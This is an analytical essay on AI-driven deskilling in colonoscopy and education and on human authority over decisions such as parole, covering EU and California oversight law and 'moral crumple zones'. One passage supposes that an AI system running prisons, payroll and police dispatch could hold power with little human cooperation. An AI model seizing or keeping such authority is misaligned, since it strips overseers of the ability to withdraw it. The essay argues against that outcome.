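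The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on only some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it before and after the doctors had begun to use it.

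In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients examined without the AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspects that the doctors had come to rely on the AI too much.

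The number of colonoscopies also rose between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The results with the AI switched on are also hard to interpret. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the earlier 28.4 percent, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both later rates. The doctors could also have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

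Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
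|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients where needed. But a moderate loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so there is little evidence about whether they kept their gains.

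Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors work without AI again. If so, doctors at a hospital that gave up AI would regain their skill, but not quickly enough to help if the system failed for only an afternoon.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies. After the centre introduced AI, doctors did not get worse at working without it. Those who were already good at finding adenomas got better, even with the AI off, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. This is some evidence that using AI can improve doctors' own skills as well as assist them. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the research team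 included developers of the system.

All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned colonoscopy before they used the AI. The studies are therefore weak evidence about the banker's successors, who might never do the work without AI.

### Simulators and AI tutors

People can practise without doing the real work. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, although few will ever have one in flight. Simulators also avoid the harm that practice on real patients can cause. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 2.9 percentage points more patients with AI than without it. If the AI caused that difference, doctors who did 1,000 colonoscopies without it for practice would miss adenomas in about 29 more patients.

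Simulation could improve on ordinary experience where cases are rare or feedback is slow. An executive who makes ten acquisitions in her career could work through a hundred past ones in a few months. For each, she would see what the buyer knew at the time, make predictions and then learn what happened. An AI tutor could choose cases that expose her weaknesses and ask why she ignored a warning sign.

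There is evidence that people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go and found that the players' moves improved markedly after AI programs began to beat the best humans. But Go players get clear results and can use a program to evaluate every move, while no simulator can evaluate every decision in a takeover.

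The design of the tutor also matters. In a study first published in 2024, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm, but the students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had practised without AI.

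An AI tutor could also teach its own mistakes. If a trainee banker learns everything from the machine she will later work with, her estimates may just be noisier copies of the machine's. The correlation between their errors would then be close to the threshold at which her estimates deserve no weight, however hard she had studied. To be useful alongside the machine, she would need to learn partly from other sources, such as the recorded outcomes of real deals, clients the machine has never dealt with and colleagues who disagree with it.

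## Who may decide, and who answers for it

Being good at making decisions doesn't give someone the authority to make them. A banker whose estimates deserve no weight may still bind her company by signing an offer, because the company has authorized her to sign. A retired judge who follows a trial in the newspapers may reach a better verdict than the court, but hers has no legal force. People could therefore keep a role in decisions even if machines did every other part better.

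### One parole decision in four parts

An invented parole case shows how the four functions that Hill distinguishes can come apart. A prisoner who has served six years of a nine-year sentence for robbery asks for release:

| Function | Question | In the parole case |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What is likely to happen? | A model estimates a 12 percent chance that he will commit a violent crime within three years |
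| Evaluation | How does the case measure up against the criteria? | He is under the board's limit of 15 percent and has somewhere to live, but he hasn't finished a required course |
| Judgment | Which grounds matter, and what follows from them? | The prison cancelled the course, so it shouldn't count against him |
| Authorization | Are those grounds enough to act on? | The board signs the release order |

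Hill uses "judgment" here for one part of a decision, a narrower meaning than the ability to decide well where no rule settles the case. A program could make the prediction and check the criteria. A language model given the prison's letter about the cancellation could probably also work out that the missing course doesn't matter. But the prison wouldn't release the prisoner on the model's recommendation, because the prison has to obey only the board.

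The board's signature means little if the board doesn't know the facts behind the decision. If a clerk's summary mentions only that the prisoner didn't finish the course, the board may well refuse him. Hill points out that further evaluation can't restore a fact left out of the file, so asking five more models to check the same summary wouldn't help.

A policy can also authorize actions in advance instead of case by case. A legislature could order the release of every prisoner with a predicted risk below 10 percent and leave the rest to the board. If 400 of 1,000 applicants were below that threshold, the board would hear 600 cases. If an official then raised the threshold to 20 percent, and another 250 applicants fell below it, the board would hear only 350. The official would have taken 250 decisions away from the board without changing the organisation chart.

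### Reasons, sanctions and elections

A prisoner who has to serve three more years can reasonably want to know why, and to dispute the answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people in his position need "a credible second look", which includes a clear way to challenge the decision, prompt and impartial reconsideration, an explanation, and a remedy. The argument draws on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who treats reasoned administration as a core of democratic legitimacy. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) adds that people would need such procedures even if the system seldom made mistakes. An agency could classify every benefit claim correctly under a rule that claimants had no way to challenge.

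This is a good argument for explanations and appeals, but it doesn't show that a person must make the first decision. A machine could list the unfinished course as the reason the prisoner failed, then change the result when he proved that the prison had cancelled the course. Human boards don't always offer much more. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that Nebraska's parole board satisfied due process by letting prisoners speak and telling them where they fell short.

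An appeal is worth little if the reviewer repeats the original mistake. Hill describes research by Kohli in which nine leading language models, from seven model families, provided only about as much information as two independent votes because their errors were correlated. The figure applies only to the tasks in that research, but a prisoner who appealed from one model to another might not get an independent opinion. A human reviewer would probably make different mistakes, which is a reason to use one. That reason depends on how people and models err, not on any special standing that people have.

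*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes a judge's legitimacy to her accountability. Higher courts can reverse her decisions, and she can be held responsible for misconduct. The paper then considers how anyone could reproduce this accountability for AI agents that act independently. A fine deters only someone who wants to keep the money, and a prison sentence would be pointless for a program that engineers can copy or restart.

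But fines can deter the company that sells the program. Suppose it saves $1 million by skipping safety checks, and regulators have a 20 percent chance of catching it. A fine of more than $5 million would make skipping the checks unprofitable on average, whether a person or a program makes each decision. So sanctions can work without a human making every decision, as long as somebody can bear them. Human decision-makers often don't bear them. American judges and parole board members, for example, are generally immune from lawsuits for damages over their decisions.

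The argument from elections is more about power than about mistakes. If a state's parole policy is too harsh, voters can replace the governor who appoints the board. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies trends that threaten democratic control, including private contractors' growing role in government decisions, and argues for judicial review in response. If a contractor sets the risk threshold and treats it as a trade secret, voters who object may not know whom to remove.

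This argument holds even if the contractor chooses a better threshold than an elected official would, because citizens need some way to get rid of rulers who turn out badly. People have to control the policy and be able to withdraw the system, but again they don't have to decide each case. The argument is also a reason not to give machines final authority. A governor who refused to leave office would need thousands of officials and police officers to keep obeying, and they could refuse. An AI system that ran the prisons, the payroll and the police dispatch would need far less cooperation.

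People can also authorize a machine by agreeing to let it decide. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that an AI arbitrator could help when two companies in a dispute struggle to find a human they both accept as impartial. Either company could refuse the arrangement, but a prisoner can't choose his parole board, so the board's authority has to come from the law.

### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's defense of human judges doesn't depend on being able to punish or remove them. He imagines a Martian who can predict every event from the positions of particles and the forces between them. Appointed as a judge, the Martian predicts what a human judge's printer would have printed, and so orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. A "syntax monster" produces the same words by calculating which patterns of text tend to follow others. Both always match the human judge. But when Tom asks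 why he has to pay, the Martian's true answer is about particles and the syntax monster's is about patterns of text, and neither is offered as a justification for the order.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks AI judges would have the same defect. His argument has three steps, in which a normative element is anything that bears on what someone ought to do, such as a rule or a precedent:

1. Human decisions can easily rest partly on a normative element, and often do.
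2. A decision that rests on no normative element at all is undesirable.
3. AI decisions rest only on correlations or causes, so they have no normative element.

AI decisions are therefore undesirable in a way that human ones need not be. He sets the standard so low that a judge who mechanically applies a rule meets it, and so does a tyrant who acts on a whim, because a whim is at least the right kind of answer to Tom's question.

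The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks it is enough for an AI judge to write persuasive arguments for its decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that those arguments wouldn't be the basis of its decisions. He also points out that many cases have no right outcome before a court decides them. The outcome becomes right partly because it came from a process people could defend in advance, and he thinks they couldn't defend a process based on correlations.

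The point about process is persuasive, but the third step is weak. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI systems only predict what people would decide or would regard as correct. Engineers train many systems to match human answers, but such a system may end up using a rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small neural network that had learned a kind of clock arithmetic, in which the numbers start again from zero after 112. The network had trained only on sums and their answers, yet it had developed a general method based on trigonometry. So we can't tell how a system decides just from how it was trained. The result doesn't prove that a large model follows legal rules, because law is much harder to analyse than clock arithmetic.

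Some evidence also suggests that models do more than predict judges. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent, while sympathy for the defendant swayed the federal judges. A syntax monster predicting those judges would have predicted the effect of sympathy too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that GPT-4o was predicting what people would call correct. But a law student who writes what she expects the examiner to call correct does something similar, and she may still be applying the law.

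He answers the objection that a judge's brain is only neurons firing by arguing that reasoning happens at the level of conscious thought and doesn't reduce to the cells underneath. He denies that anything similar could arise from an algorithm, but he relies on what he calls a widespread consensus about minds and doesn't show why a machine couldn't also have reasons at a higher level.

People's stated reasons aren't always the basis of their choices either. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People usually didn't notice, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges also lack reasons, that doesn't justify appointing machines that lack them. He is right, but human judges would then differ less from machines.

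He admits that juries are a powerful objection because they give no reasons. He suggests that jurors decide questions of fact, for which correlations are acceptable, or that each juror has private reasons. He isn't sure that these replies work, and says he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

His treatment of breathalysers leaves a larger gap. He thinks they are acceptable because the law makes the demand and the device is only part of that demand. By that reasoning, a legislature could order the release of any prisoner whose risk a model puts below 10 percent. Lawmakers could therefore automate a good deal, as long as they make the rule themselves. His argument is stronger against a model that applies an open standard such as reasonable care, because lawmakers wouldn't have decided what the standard requires.

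### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require a human role, but often a small one. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by having an employee simply follow the score.

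The GDPR doesn't cover authorities that carry out criminal penalties, so a European parole board would come under a separate directive. That directive bans purely automated decisions that harm the person, unless a law authorizes them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to disregard the system's output, override it or stop the system. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to make or approve each decision, but a non-binding passage in the Act's preamble says that people should still make the final decisions in courts.

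These duties don't apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the first date from August 2026, according to National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for older systems that public authorities use. A parole board could therefore use an existing risk tool for several more years before Article 14 applied to it.

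California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on AI and firing on 30 September 2026. The law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use the system's output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee a written notice with a human contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

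The reviewer may corroborate the decision using the same data that produced it. Suppose a system recommends firing a driver for lateness because the depot's clock runs ten minutes fast. A manager who checks only the depot's log will also conclude that he was late. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". But if the employee proves that the employer used a system, the employer has to show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

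Other new California laws protect particular professions. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. According to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, lawyers may not fully hand core legal work, such as drafting briefs, over to AI.

*Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) found no judicial system in which AI has replaced human judges. After misleading reports about a "robot judge", Estonia's justice ministry stated that it wasn't developing one. A European judges' association declared in 2025 that AI should never replace human judges, though its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that even as an aid, AI has had modest effects at most on pretrial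 and sentencing decisions.

### Blame without control

A rule that keeps a person in the process may only give the public someone to blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the human operator of an automated system instead protects the technology and the company behind it.

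In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. She had some control, since she could have braked if she had been watching. But Uber had her watch for hours with almost nothing to do, a task people are known to do badly, and had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving.

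A parole board could end up in a similar position. A member who gets 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If a file takes 40 minutes to read properly, she can read 12 and has to sign the other 108 unread. Hill argues that holding someone formally accountable gives limited assurance when that person lacks the relevant grounds or can't effectively intervene. So she needs fewer cases, the full files, and the power to refuse a recommendation.

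In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, found that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. Suppose an agency's officers make mistakes in 10 percent of cases and a vendor's program in 20 percent. The agency would normally reject the program, but buys it once the vendor adds human review. If the reviewers catch one mistake in ten, the error rate is 18 percent, and the oversight rule has helped make decisions worse than when the officers made them.

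Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee it in practice. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the people. His proposal seems right, and an agency could test the oversight inexpensively by slipping known mistakes into the reviewers' cases and counting how many they catch.

### The price of a human decision

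If the machine is better, keeping people in charge leads to avoidable errors. Suppose, using invented error rates, that people decide 5 percent of cases wrongly and a machine 2 percent. In 10,000 cases, people make 500 errors and the machine makes 200, so leaving the decisions to people results in 300 extra errors. If each error costs the person affected $2,000, the extra errors cost $600,000 in total, or $60 per case.

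Some people would pay $60 to have a person decide, and societies already make similar choices when they hold jury trials and elections without requiring proof that these produce the best decisions. But the 300 people who suffer the extra errors may not be the ones who value a human decision. A benefits agency could let each claimant choose, so that those who preferred a person would accept the higher risk themselves. This wouldn't work for parole, because other people may suffer if the board releases the wrong prisoner.

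The number of errors also depends on what the human reviewers do. Suppose the machine decides all 10,000 cases and 1,000 people appeal to a human reviewer, including 100 of the 200 whose cases the machine got wrong. The reviewers might correct 60 of those errors but wrongly reverse 4 percent of the 900 correct decisions, which would add 36 errors.

| Who decides | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
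| People decide every case | 500 |
| The machine decides every case | 200 |
| The machine decides and people hear appeals | 176 |

Even if the reviewers wrongly reversed 10 percent of the correct decisions, the total would be 230 errors, so the human role would add 30 errors instead of 300. But appeals can't fix everything, because a prisoner whom the machine wrongly releases has no reason to appeal.

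Error counts can also leave out who the errors affect. Two hundred errors that all fall on people from one town may be worse than 500 scattered at random, because the same group is harmed every time. Comparing totals also works only if people agree on what an error is, which for parole depends partly on whose values are used.

### Whether the role would last

Lawmakers can weaken or repeal a legal requirement. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, calling it "overly broad". The law he signed a year later is narrower. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. The new law doesn't apply where a union contract explicitly waives it and provides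 its own protection from algorithmic management. If machines became clearly more accurate, employers and some of their employees might both ask for weaker rules.

Liability could speed this up by giving firms a reason to remove people from the decisions. In the illustration, a firm that had to pay $2,000 for every error would owe $1 million if people decided all the cases and $400,000 if the machine did. Lawmakers who want a human decision for its own sake have to require one, because holding firms responsible for bad outcomes won't produce it.

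Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, expects institutions to have to change more than this. Models now rank job applicants, draft diagnoses and certify reports, so he thinks AI has made competent-looking judgment abundant, as well as prediction, and he disputes the view that judgment stays scarce. Hill would call much of this work machine evaluation. For Lovén, the scarce things are now verified claims, legitimacy, a reliable record of who or what produced a document, and "integration capacity", meaning how much delegated judgment a community will tolerate before it stops treating an institution's decisions as authoritative. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) makes the same argument about journals, and warns that a journal that automates peer review without better ways to verify results will accelerate an arms race with the people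 submitting papers.

Lovén proposes three ways to change professional licences. A licence could cover one AI-assisted way of working, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. It could make holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, even if they weren't careless. Or auditors could certify the whole workflow instead of the person. He also wants governments to treat AI policy as a redesign of institutions, and to build verification and record-keeping tools as shared resources instead of commercial products. He wants researchers to study how reforms interact when companies exploit the gaps between them.

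The liability proposal would give the signature consequences, but it could also create Elish's problem. A doctor strictly liable for 200 AI diagnoses a day can't check them all, so she would mostly be providing insurance, which a company could do better. Certifying the workflow avoids this, because auditors would have to examine how much time and information she gets.

Lovén's essay is an opinion piece and doesn't test these ideas. He suggests ways to measure whether a community still accepts an institution's decisions, such as how often people dissent and how many choose a human-only track when the institution offers one. The choice of track is probably the better measure, because prisoners who stopped appealing against a model's decisions might have come to accept them or might have stopped expecting anyone to listen.
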